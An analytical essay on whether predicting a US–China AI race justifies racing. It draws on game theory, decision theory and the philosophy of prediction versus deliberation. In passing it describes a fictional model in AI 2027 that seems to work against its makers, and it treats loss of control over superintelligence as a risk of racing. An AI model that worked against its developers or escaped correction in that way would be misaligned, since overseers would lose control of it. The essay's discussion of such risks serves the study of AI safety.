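# Whether a forecast of an AI race can justify racing

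## How a forecast of an AI race becomes an argument for racing

In an AI race, several developers or states each hurry to build advanced artificial intelligence before the others do. People have predicted such a race for years, most often between the United States and China, and many of them have concluded that because the other side will race, their own side should too.

That sentence begins with what somebody else is going to do and ends with what "we" ought to do. A rival's plans can be an excellent reason to change one's own. But anyone who accepts the argument must also accept many other assumptions, which the people who use it rarely state.

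The prize in an AI race is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far beyond that level.

### What counts as a forecast, and what counts as racing

An unconditional forecast gives the overall probability of an event, while a conditional forecast gives its probability if a particular actor takes a particular action. Suppose (the numbers are invented) a forecaster gives China an 80% chance of racing if the United States races and a 20% chance if it doesn't, and thinks the United States is as likely to race as not. Her unconditional forecast of Chinese racing is then 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%. An American official who hears only "50%" doesn't learn that his own government's choice changes the probability by 60 percentage points, which is the fact he most needs.

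Racing means prioritizing speed relative to rivals over caution in AI development. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), a philosophical critique, defines racing mainly by motive: an actor races if its decisions about frontier AI come mainly from the wish to reach AGI before anyone else. According to the paper, a racer's priorities are therefore to avoid rules and voluntary limits that would slow its own work and to slow everyone else's. By this definition, a country can invest heavily in AI without racing, as can a company that releases a new product every month. Restraint means slowing, pausing or not starting development that an actor could pursue, so a country that lacks the chips to build a system shows no restraint by not building it.

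The claim that a nation should race can be prudential or moral. A prudential justification shows that an action serves the actor's interests, and a moral justification shows that it is right when everyone affected counts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum address the prudential version, on which a nation should race if racing is good for that nation, because it is less demanding. The moral version also requires that a win by this particular country be much better for the world. But the prudential version works for any country. If national self-interest justifies Washington in racing because Beijing will, it also justifies Beijing in racing because Washington will. An American who argues that only America should race therefore needs the moral version.

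### Two famous forecasts, and what their authors recommend

In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay, former OpenAI employee Aschenbrenner (2024) both predicts an AI race and recommends one. "The AGI race has begun," he writes on the opening page. He extrapolates from three trends: computing power for AI grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, algorithms become more efficient at about the same rate, and developers keep finding ways to turn chatbots into agents that can do a job. He concludes that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". Hundreds of millions of AGIs could then automate AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. He also expects the US government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

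Aschenbrenner moves from prediction to prescription in his chapter on China, titled "The Free World Must Prevail". In his summary of the chapter, he says that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, that China is still in the running, and that the survival of the free world is at stake. He then asks whether "we" can keep "our" preeminence. One of the chapter's subheadings, as Aalborg University lists them for a course, is "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety". The move to prescription is even plainer in the *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum, which goes straight from how bad a Chinese win would be to what the United States must do about it. Aschenbrenner calls the control of systems much smarter than humans an unsolved problem and says failure could easily be catastrophic. He still describes an all-out race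 with the Chinese Communist Party as the lucky outcome and all-out war as the unlucky one.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) predicts much the same race but does not recommend it. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. American officials eventually put everything into winning, and tentative Chinese approaches about an arms control treaty fail. Kokotajlo and colleagues say at the outset that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal is predictive accuracy. In a footnote, they observe that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of making the prediction come true. They deny doing so, writing, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!"

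Characters in *AI 2027* treat the forecast of a race as a reason to race, but the scenario itself does not. OpenBrain's safety team wants to shelve a model that seems to be working against its makers. The company's leaders hesitate because DeepCent, their Chinese rival, is two months behind and a pause might hand China the lead. In one ending a committee of executives and officials votes to slow down, and in the other the company races on. The endings are something like conditional forecasts, one for each choice. *AI 2027* states a preference for slowing down, though it says its slowdown ending is not a roadmap. The scenario is a warning, so it can be cited as evidence that the argument for racing will sway people in power, but not as a reason to race.

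A scenario is also a fairly limited forecast, since it follows only one of many possible paths. The authors added a note to AI 2027 in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI when they published it, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

Someone can be more confident than the forecasters that a race will happen and still dread it. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the race ending as the only realistic one of the scenario's two endings, and rapidly growing AI power as the core danger.

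In July 2026, Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo described to the legal site Lawfare as "not a prediction, it's a recommendation". Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the team's call for a deal among all the major powers to avoid a race to superintelligence. In the scenario, as Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems build better AI systems at increasing speed. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. Kokotajlo admits that the story assumes the government does what his team recommends, so it is not evidence that a deal will happen. The team's earlier forecast of a race, *AI 2027*, was not evidence that racing would be a good idea.

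### The argument, premise by premise

With the missing beliefs written in, the argument looks like this:

1. Advanced AI is feasible soon. (Forecast)
2. The first actor to control it gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. (Conditional forecast)
3. It would be very bad if a rival held that advantage. (Evaluation)
4. The rival is racing or will race. (Forecast)
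5. Our restraint would not change that. (Comparison of two conditional forecasts)
6. Therefore we should race. (Recommendation)

"They will race, so we should" consists of lines 4 and 6.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list the first four lines as the assumptions that typically motivate racing. They don't discuss the claim that restraint would change nothing until later, when they answer an objection. They take no stand on whether an actor should race if it is certain that its opponent will race no matter what, because they think no actor is ever certain of that.

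In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz divides the argument differently and identifies a few more steps. He separates the claim that some possible AI technology would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage from the claim that the United States can build it now, soon enough to justify the cost. Someone could easily believe the first and doubt the second. Two further claims are that American dominance would be good and that racing is America's best option even after its rivals react. He complains that advocates of racing usually argue only about the last claim and leave the others in the background.

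He also notices that advocates could argue that racing is worth it even if it provokes China into racing too, but more commonly say that China would race anyway. The second argument is much more convenient for them, because if China's conduct doesn't depend on America's, then American racing doesn't provoke China, and nobody has to weigh the harm of doing so. But it relies on the claim that restraint would change nothing, which is a claim about two hypothetical futures and just about the hardest kind of claim on the list to check.

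The forecast that the rival will race is disputed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, writing in 2025, denied that a race to AGI was under way. They argued that governments were investing relatively little in cutting-edge AI, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and many frontier models were open for anyone to download. Mateusz judged that China, as of early 2025, was mostly interested in particular applications of AI and did not seem especially eager to race for dominance. The situation is changing fast, and a reader in late 2026 would want more recent assessments. But these judgements show that the claim that a rival is racing needs its own evidence. Heavy spending on AI, whether Chinese or American, is not enough to settle it.

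Line 3 is the only one of the five premises that is a value judgement, so forecasting skill cannot establish it. Most people who discuss the subject find it obvious that an authoritarian state should not hold power over everyone else, but at least one writer disagrees. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a blog post from before GPT-5 existed, Scott Alexander argues that if AI compressed millennia of progress into a few years and stayed under human control, there would be so much wealth that it would matter surprisingly little who was in charge, provided that person wasn't a sadist. His argument depends heavily on that proviso, as he more or less admits. Still, it is a reminder that people tend to judge this premise by picturing the present world, when the premise is about an extremely strange one.

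Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because racing has dangers of its own. It makes loss of control more likely, meaning that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and nobody can correct it. It may also tempt the losing side to strike first. So the argument needs one more value judgment, that we are better off if both sides race than if only the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the possibility that this is false, since human extinction may well be worse than an adversary's dominance, but they set that possibility aside and argue on their opponents' terms. Mateusz makes the related point that a country can finish a race stronger relative to its rival and still be worse off than if the race had never happened.

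### What would winning be?

The premise about decisive advantage also gives the race a goal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race needs a defined goal, which is why there is no such thing as a GDP race. The only candidate they can find in AI is a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in 2014 for an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". If no such advantage can be won, coming second is much less frightening, because the losers can catch up, or at least band together.

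In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that the race has no finish line. Their main evidence is how fast knowledge spreads in this field. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and kept quiet about the methods, but the release showed that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own version four months later. Anthropic has reported that Chinese firms copied its models' abilities through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Politicians who talk about winning the race don't usually mention what a lasting win would require. Arbel and Tokson argue that if every lead is temporary, the only lasting way to win is to use a temporary lead to disable the other side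 for good, by conquest, by destroying its capacity for AI research, or by a credible threat of annihilation.

The argument is strong for AI as it has developed so far, but it has two weaknesses. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machinery have lasted for decades, which they attribute to the factories, capital and hands-on know-how involved. But AI depends on chips too, and by their own account much of the American lead before o1 depended on them. They also change the argument when they turn to superintelligence. They accept that its strategic advantages are "potentially enormous" but object that building it before anyone can control it would be reckless. That may be right, but it's a different objection from saying that the race has no finish line.

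Alexander had reached the same conclusion through a dilemma. He observes that nobody asks who won the electricity race or the car race. Some inventors got rich, the balance of power stayed roughly the same, and every developed country now has both technologies. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. Stealth bombers are more typical, since a country that lags behind just has slightly worse planes. He argues that AI would resemble nuclear weapons only if, past some threshold, it improved itself so explosively that a six-month lead became unbridgeable overnight. But then nobody would have time to correct the system's mistakes as it grew, so whoever crossed the threshold first would most likely lose control of it. He complains that people treat AI as too ordinary to need safety work and yet too momentous to allow any delay. He was sceptical of such explosions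 when he wrote this, but he later did the final rewrite of *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up algorithmic progress about fiftyfold, so the dilemma may be more relevant now than he first thought.

An intermediate possibility is that a decisive advantage might depend on the size of the gap between rivals and not on any single threshold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered capability levels, where an actor at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would then have to get far ahead and stay there while its rivals stole its models or sabotaged its data centres. Mateusz doubts that even a big lead would be enough, and cites the American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq against opponents that were weaker by every measure. His other example, the North Sentinel islanders who have repelled visitors with stone-age weapons, is less convincing because,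 as he partly concedes, nobody has had much reason to conquer them. He finds that advocates of racing mostly don't say what they would do with the lead. His exception is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who at least proposes a coalition of democracies that would use its lead as leverage over everyone else.

The dispute therefore depends on whether AI that improves AI can widen a gap faster than copying, theft and sabotage close it, which nobody has settled. Either answer weakens the argument for racing, because the acceleration needed to create a winner also makes the winner less likely to stay in control.

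### Two games

Writers on the race often describe it using game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its basic concept is the best response, which is the choice that gives an actor the best result given what the others do. These writers keep returning to two simple games in which each side either races or shows restraint. The tables rank the four possible outcomes from 1st (best) to 4th (worst), with our ranking before the comma and the rival's after it.

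| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We show restraint | 2nd, 2nd | 4th, 1st |
| We race | 1st, 4th | 3rd, 3rd |

If the rival shows restraint, racing gets us our first choice and restraint only our second. If the rival races, racing gets us our third choice and restraint our fourth. So we race either way. The rival reasons the same way, so both race, though each ranks that outcome below mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute this ranking of outcomes to the advocates of racing.

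| Stag hunt | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We show restraint | 1st, 1st | 4th, 2nd |
| We race | 2nd, 4th | 3rd, 3rd |

The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them can catch a hare alone. A hunter should stay if he expects the others to stay, and go after a hare if he expects them to leave. The only change from the prisoner's dilemma is that each side prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, perhaps because even an uncontested race is dangerous. Each side therefore does best to hold back if it expects the other to, but it should still race if it expects the other to race.

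In the argument "they will race, so we should", the forecast matters only if the game is something like a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, we should race whatever the rival does, so learning the rival's plans would change nothing. In a stag hunt, a forecast that the rival will race gives us a reason to race, but good evidence that the rival will hold back gives us a reason to hold back too. Advocates of racing seem to combine assumptions from both games. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, these advocates assume that there would be no urgent need to race without a racing rival, which is hard to reconcile with ranking racing alone above every other outcome.

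Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to move the game from the first table towards the second. They start with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for lone restraint. They cut mutual racing to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is less certain than its advocates think. Racing alone is then worth the same as mutual restraint, so they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but with these numbers it still never does worse than restraint and does better if the rival races, so the table alone gives nobody a reason to hold back.

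Their case for restraint depends instead on the idea that an actor who holds back makes its opponent less likely to race. They acknowledge that their matrix doesn't fully capture this effect, and neither table above captures it. To find a best response, one holds the rival's choice fixed and varies one's own, so anyone who takes advice about the AI race directly from such a table has assumed that our restraint would not change what the rival does.

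## Predicting what an agent will do and deciding what to do

Anyone who uses a payoff table to decide what to do must predict the rival's choice and make her own. Philosophers have argued for decades about how predicting an action differs from deciding on it, mostly using examples about exams, walks and wine. The difference matters for an AI race because people also forecast what their own side will do, and can then forget that they have a choice about it.

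Suppose an AI laboratory's new model is nearly ready. The safety team wants three more months of testing, and a competitor will probably release something similar in six weeks. If the director skips the tests to release first, her laboratory is racing. She could ask the company's forecaster, "Will we race?" The forecaster notes that she skipped tests before each of the last four releases and answers "90%". The forecaster is taking the predictive stance, which means treating an action as an event and estimating its likelihood from evidence. The director could also treat the question as one about what to do, and think about the tests, the customers and the people a faulty model might harm. She would then be taking the deliberative stance, which means treating an action as one's own to choose and weighing the reasons for and against it.

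### Two meanings of "we're going to race"

The modern discussion starts with Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Anscombe distinguishes predicting an action from expressing an intention to do it by how the speaker would defend the statement, rather than relying on our intuitive sense of the difference. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, a set of university notes, gives the example "I am going to fail this exam". A student who hasn't opened the textbook might say this as a prediction, and a student who plans to hand in a blank page might say it to express an intention. Grammar can't separate the two, because the words are the same. But the first student would defend the statement with evidence that he will fail, while the second would give her reasons for failing, meaning whatever makes failure look useful or attractive to her.

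The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* entry describes a test based on the question "Why?", which Anscombe uses to ask for a reason for acting. Suppose the director announces, "We're going to race," and someone asks why. The director could give a reason for racing by answering, "Because the first good product keeps the customers." "Because we always do" would only be evidence that the laboratory will race, which is a strange answer from the person who runs it.

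A speaker can inform, give an order and make a decision with one sentence. In Anscombe's example, a doctor tells a patient, in front of a nurse, that the nurse will take him to the operating theatre. This informs the patient and orders the nurse, and the doctor may be making the decision as he speaks. Laboratory directors do the same at staff meetings. If a director tells staff that the laboratory will race, a journalist in the room could correctly report that it is expected to race without noticing that the director had just made the decision.

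Later in the book, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, he has bought the wrong thing, but if the detective writes down butter, the record is wrong. Likewise, if the laboratory skips tests that the forecaster expected it to run, the forecaster should correct his forecast. If the director had planned to run those tests, the laboratory should correct its conduct.

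Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart drew a stronger conclusion in "Decision, Intention and Certainty" (1958). People don't know what they will do until they decide, and the certainty they usually have afterwards doesn't come from studying their own past behaviour. Hampshire and Hart thought that someone who claims to be certain, on the evidence alone, that she will do something implies that the act won't be fully voluntary, because she expects to do it whatever she decides.

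Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) extends the contrast to knowledge of one's own mind. Liu and Price's *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019) explains his view with an example about the weather. If you ask whether I believed yesterday that it would rain, I look for evidence about myself, but if you ask whether I believe it's raining now, I look out of the window. Moran worries about people who look for evidence about themselves when they should be making up their minds. He discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's gambler, who has sworn to stop and now, at the table, inspects his resolution to see whether it's strong enough to keep him from gambling. It can't do that by itself, because he has to keep to it. A director does something similar when her safety team asks for a decision and she answers, "knowing us, we'll probably race," though she may well be right about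 the odds.

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, thinks that talk of two stances or points of view has done some damage, because it suggests that nobody can occupy both at once. She instead distinguishes two questions. Anyone can ask *whether the laboratory will* race, but only the people in charge can ask *whether to*. Different reasons bear on each question, and answering one never amounts to answering the other. In her example, neuroscientists implant a chip in your brain and tell you, truthfully, that it will make you decide to take a walk at lunchtime. You now predict that you will walk, but to walk on purpose you still have to decide to, and you will do that because of the sunshine or the exercise, not because of evidence about the chip.

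She also rejects the link that Hampshire and Hart made between certainty and lack of control. A patient whose genetic condition has a 30% chance of turning fatal is uncertain about an outcome she can't affect. A woman about to marry someone she adores may be certain that she will, although it depends on her decision. Only the patient should treat the outcome as fixed and plan around it. To meet the objection that the bride is certain because she has already decided, Hieronymi imagines someone whose best friend predicts that she will adopt a child. This person trusts her friend and believes the prediction, but she hasn't yet worked through the reasons or made the decision. Believing her friend doesn't stop her from making it.

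If this is right, raising the forecast from 90% to 99% would not change how much control the director has over her laboratory.

### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

Two philosophers of decision theory, Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, denied that she could accept even the 90%. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes the weak thesis that a person who is choosing doesn't assign probabilities of zero or one to her options from the strong thesis that she assigns them no probabilities at all. Spohn and Levi defend the strong thesis, which Levi summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". On their view, the forecaster can say 90%, and so can the director once she has stopped deliberating, but she assigns no probability while she is deciding.

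Their main argument uses an old method of measuring belief. A bet has a price and pays a stake if it wins. If someone would as happily buy as sell a bet that costs 90 and pays 200, her betting rate is 90/200, or 45%, and the method takes that to be her probability. Spohn's argument, in Rabinowicz's reconstruction and with his numbers, runs like this for the director:

1. She values caution 4 units more than racing.
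2. Someone offers her a bet that her laboratory will race. It costs 10 and pays 15. If she takes the bet and races, she gains 5 and gives up 4, so she should do both.
3. Now the bet costs 4 and pays 6. The ratio is still two-thirds, but she would gain only 2, which isn't worth racing for. She should refuse.
4. Her willingness to bet therefore depends on the net gain and not on the odds, so she has no betting rate for racing.
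5. A probability is a betting rate, so she has no probability for racing either.

Levi combines the bet and the act into a single choice. Suppose caution is worth 10 to the director and racing 6, and someone offers her a bet on caution. She has four options, because she can take or refuse the bet and race or not. Taking the bet and being cautious is worth 10 plus her net gain from the bet. Even if the price equals the stake, so that she gains nothing, the package is still worth 10, which beats 6. She should therefore accept any price up to the full stake, which makes her betting rate for caution 100% and her probability of racing zero. But Levi also holds that an act you are certain not to do isn't an option for you. Racing would then stop being an option simply because it's the worse choice, and there would be nothing left for the rules of rational choice to exclude. Levi avoids this result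 by denying that she had any such probabilities.

Rabinowicz finds a gap in each argument. Spohn assumes that once the director has bet on racing she is sure to race, but betting on an act is not the same as deciding to do it. She could be sure only if she were certain of her own rationality, but then she would already know which option she'd choose, which contradicts even the weak thesis. Levi assumes that someone who would accept a package would also accept each part of it separately. Rabinowicz's counterexample is a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to swerve and accelerate but should not accelerate if he has any doubt that he'll swerve. Likewise, the director may be willing to be cautious and bet that she will be, but still refuse the bet by itself because she doesn't quite trust herself.

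Rabinowicz concedes that the offer of a bet gives the agent a new motive, so no ordinary bet can measure how likely she thinks she is to race. But he treats this as a flaw in the method of measurement. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, agrees, and imagines being offered a bet that pays a million dollars if he falls asleep tonight. He is normally confident that he'll fall asleep, but the bet would undermine the confidence it was supposed to measure, because he now pictures himself at five in the morning, pounding the pillow in a panic.

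Rabinowicz designs a bet that would, in principle, reveal the director's probability of racing. She agrees to a price and a stake, and the other party chooses afterwards whether she is buying or selling. She has no idea which it will be, so the deal gives her no motive to race or to hold back. Suppose the stake is 100, the price is 70 and she thinks racing 90% likely. Buying is worth 90 − 70 = 20 to her, but selling is worth −20, so she refuses if she judges a deal by its worst case. She accepts only at a price of 90, which matches her probability and makes both sides of the deal worth nothing to her. Rabinowicz admits that people are almost never so completely uncertain about which side of a bet they'll be on.

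Hájek also argues directly against the thesis, and several of his cases apply to the director. Suppose she reads a file on an unnamed laboratory, concludes that it is 90% likely to race, and then discovers that the laboratory is her own. It would be odd if her opinion then vanished. Or suppose she believes that regulators will investigate if and only if her laboratory races. If she can't have a probability for racing, she can't have one for an investigation either, although she isn't deliberating about what regulators do. She could hardly forecast an industry-wide race either, if it depended on her own conduct. Hájek adds that groups deliberate and hold beliefs too, so the thesis should apply to them, and he finds it especially implausible there. For example, a board can record in its minutes that the company will probably race and then vote on whether it should.

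Spohn had another argument, and Rabinowicz reports that Spohn considers it the real source of the thesis's appeal. It says that people choose the act they like best, however probable it is, so the probability plays no part in the choice. Rabinowicz answers that people can at least use the probability to decide where to spend their time, since few think hard about an unattractive option that they'll almost certainly reject. Hájek points to theories of choice in which these probabilities play a large part. In Brian Skyrms's model, a person starts with a probability for each option and uses those probabilities to calculate what the options are worth. She then raises the probability of the better ones and repeats the calculation until one option has nearly all the probability. Skyrms used the model to study the arms race, among other things.

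Levi (2007) replied to Rabinowicz in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* and kept to his own view. Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, thinks Hájek refuted some bad arguments but missed the most plausible version of the thesis. She describes its defenders as objecting to *taking into account* predictions of one's own choice, rather than to having them. Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about words. They imagine a man whose phone estimates his next choice from his purchases and restaurant bookings. The agent has a probability for its current choice if it includes both the man and his phone, but perhaps not if it is the man alone.

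### What the director can do with the 90%

Even if the strong thesis is false, as seems likely, and the director can believe the forecast while she deliberates, she still can't use it as a reason to race. In a 2002 passage that Liu and Price quote, James Joyce, a decision theorist who rejects the thesis completely, calls reasoning from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this" "always fallacious". He thinks that people who are deciding may ignore evidence about what they're likely to choose, because the decision itself will be better evidence. Once the director decides to run the tests, and assuming that the laboratory does what she decides, her four earlier releases and the 90% forecast based on them will be little evidence about this release.

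Joyce limits this freedom to the act that a person is deciding on now and that depends only on her decision. It doesn't cover her later choices or a competitor's choices.

"Always" may be slightly too strong. Hieronymi describes someone who expects the neuroscientists to make her walk at lunchtime and decides to walk now because she'd rather not wait around. That seems sensible, but she expects an outside force to produce the walk, and her dislike of waiting is a separate reason to go now. The director would have a similar excuse if she expected her board to overrule her and release the model anyway. She might then do better to help prepare a decent release than to resist. If nobody is going to overrule her, the forecast rests only on what she will probably decide, and that gives her no reason to release the model.

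She can still learn from the number. She might ask why she always skips the tests, and whether the excuses she used last time were true. Her safety team should take it into account and prepare for an early release. And if the forecaster shows it to her, she may race less, out of annoyance. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, suggests that if an agent is free to choose, even full information about her won't always make her predictable. A director who always defies the forecasts she sees is a simple example, since any definite prediction shown to her will be false.

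### Professor Procrastinate founds a laboratory

A forecast of one's own later conduct is harder to deal with. The director can decide today what to do about this release, but she can't make herself careful in two years' time just by deciding to be careful now. Even Levi allows her to assign probabilities to her own later choices, as she does to other people's.

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave the standard case in "Oughts, Options, and Actualism" (1986). A journal invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. He could write it, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never finish, which is the worst outcome for everyone. If he declines, the journal will find a slightly less qualified reviewer who will write it. Should he accept?

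Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, say he should not accept. Actualists judge an option by what would actually happen if the person took it, including what he would go on to do. Possibilists say he should accept, because a person should do his part in the best course of action open to him over time, and here that course is to accept and then write.

Now suppose the director hasn't founded her laboratory yet. Founding it and staying careful would be worth 10 to the world, staying out 6, and founding it and then cutting corners nothing. She knows that under pressure she'd cut corners, although nobody would force her to. A possibilist tells her to enter, because entering and staying careful is the best thing she can do. An actualist tells her to stay out, because 6 is better than nothing. She doesn't need to be certain of her weakness for the actualist's advice to hold. If *p* is the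 probability that she cuts corners, entering is worth 10 × (1 − *p*) on average, which exceeds 6 only when *p* is below 40%. (Whether staying out is really worth 6 depends on who enters instead, which is a separate dispute.)

The obvious drawback of possibilism is that people who follow its advice can end up with no book review, or a catastrophe. Critics of actualism complain that it rewards vice, because the less the director can trust herself, the less it requires of her, and a sufficiently unreliable person would have hardly any duties. Jackson and Pargetter reply that Procrastinate still ought to accept and write, and that he fails in this duty if he declines. They accept the awkward result that he ought to do both things but ought not to do the first. Others, including Douglas Portmore, defend a middle position called securitism, on which what a person ought to do depends on what she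 can secure by the intentions she forms now. The director may enter if some plan she could adopt today would keep her careful, but she should stay out if no present resolution would last.

The practical question therefore becomes one of strategy, as it does for Hieronymi. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast. Procrastinate could place a side bet on finishing the review. The director could give the safety team a veto she can't revoke. Each strategy changes the evidence for the forecast, making it reasonable to expect better conduct. Hieronymi still sees something sad in this, because people who plan around their own future decisions are treating themselves as somebody else. In a company, the person who cuts corners in two years may actually be somebody else, since the director could have a successor who isn't bound by her resolve.

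If no strategy is available, she could simply try harder. Hieronymi thinks that whether this is wise depends partly on the risk to others, and that it looks irresponsible for Procrastinate. It looks worse for someone who would be gambling with other people's lives. A developer who expects to cut corners, and has only a sincere promise to set against that expectation, should not enter the race.

Planning around one's own weakness can also be corrupt. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, defends self-prediction but puts a limit on it, which Hieronymi illustrates with his character Pierre. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray a friend's secret eventually, so he tells it now, while it will impress the popular crowd. In another version, he tells it now because he would otherwise blurt it out later, when it would do his friend far more harm. The prediction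 is the same in both versions, but only the first Pierre benefits from his failing. White proposes that people shouldn't use their expected wrongdoing to collect benefits that a better person would have to give up. A director who says "we'll drop the safety tests sooner or later, so let's do it this year and get the market share" is reasoning like the first Pierre.

### When the forecast is about a group

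"There will be a race" is a prediction about several laboratories together, but each director can read it as a prediction about the others. If the directors of laboratories A, B and C each treat the other two laboratories' actions as given, nobody considers what all three should do. If the laboratories were divisions of one company, a chief executive who merely predicted that they would race each other would seem to have misunderstood that her job is to decide what they do.

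Donald Regan studied a miniature version of the problem in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). Two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. The total good is 10 if both push, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. With holding back in place of pushing, and two laboratories that both care about the total, the table looks like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10 | 0 |
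| A races | 0 | 6 |

Unlike in the stag hunt, racing alone is as bad here as holding back alone. Suppose that both race. Each director is right that racing is her best response, because switching alone would reduce the total from 6 to 0. Both have predicted correctly and chosen the act with the best consequences in their circumstances, yet they end up with 6 when they could have had 10. Regan concluded that a rule concerned only with which act each person performs can't guarantee that the people who follow it will do as well as they could together, and that the rule must also govern how they think about one another.

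His own theory, cooperative utilitarianism, is therefore a procedure:

1. Be ready to take part in a joint effort to produce the best results.
2. Find out which of the other agents are ready too.
3. Work out what the remaining agents will do.
4. Identify the best combination of acts for the willing group, given what the others will do.
5. Do your part in it.

The director then predicts what the laboratories that won't cooperate will do and chooses together with those that will cooperate. The procedure doesn't automatically lead to restraint. If C is going to race no matter what, the best combination for A and B might be to share their safety tests and keep developing, or for A to continue while B moves its staff to safety research.

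Most of the difficulty is in step 2. A and B may each be willing only if they believe the other is, so each waits for evidence that depends on the other. Regan discusses this circularity at length. His theory also assumes that the people involved want the best outcome for everybody, so a laboratory that mainly wants to beat its competitors does not get past step 1.

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed a related idea, called team reasoning, which requires only a goal that the members share. A team reasoner asks, "What should we do?" and then does her part, instead of looking for her own best response. The usual example is a game in which two people who can't communicate each choose High or Low. They win 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low and nothing if they differ. High seems obviously right, but a player looking for her best response has reason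 to choose it only if she already expects the other player to. If she expects Low, her best response is Low. A team reasoner can immediately answer that both should choose High.

Bacharach, in *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006), treated this as a matter of psychology. Whether people see a problem as "ours" depends on how it strikes them, and a sensible team reasoner allows for colleagues who don't see it that way. In the example of the two laboratories, suppose that a director who doesn't think as a team member races. If each director independently has an 80% chance of thinking as a team member, a plan to hold back yields 0.8² × 10 + 0.2² × 6 = 6.64 on average, against 6 for a plan to race. At 70% it yields only 5.44, so racing is the better plan. The two plans are equal at 75%. Sugden instead requires assurance, meaning that a person has reason to do her part only if she has good grounds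 to believe that the others are reasoning in the same way.

Someone could object that "What should we do?" is an empty question here because there is no "we" to answer it. A company has a board that can adopt a plan and employees who can carry it out, while "the AI industry" has neither. Team reasoners can reply that they don't need a group mind, since individuals do all the reasoning and each decides only on her own part. That is correct, but without some institution through which the directors can reassure one another, Sugden's condition fails and Bacharach's percentage is probably low. A director who then holds back as a loyal member of an imaginary team gets the 0 in the table. So the objection doesn't show that the question is confused, but the answer does depend on facts about the other directors and what they know of each other. Those facts can change, unless collective restraint is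 impossible for some further reason.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, thinks that coordination often needs less organisation than this. Practically nobody eats sand, because almost everybody can see that it's a bad idea. People who find Victorian clothes beautiful don't wear them to work, because it isn't done. Neither case required a treaty. If advanced AI is likely to kill the people who build it, spreading that information might be enough to stop them, as it is with sand. This only helps with developers who believe it, and Grace says that irrational people and people with unusual values would remain a problem. A stigma on reckless development could also influence people who don't accept the reasons behind it.

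### Who "we" are

Grace also objects to how people use the word "we". She finds that in sentences such as "if we slow down, the other side might win", speakers usually mean the AI safety community, the United States, themselves, or themselves and their readers. They rarely say which, or explain why they are planning for that group. If that group has no good options, they tend to conclude that there are none, although some other group might have plenty.

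Grace gives the example of a United States that would be willing to pass laws against dangerous AI but holds back for fear that China would rush ahead. China could then propose that both slow down, and the United States would agree. An American who asks only what America should do misses this option, because she treats China's conduct as a fixed prediction. Grace suggests telling the relevant people in China about it. She had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia, perhaps a hundred of whom wrote back, and found it much like dealing with researchers in the United States.

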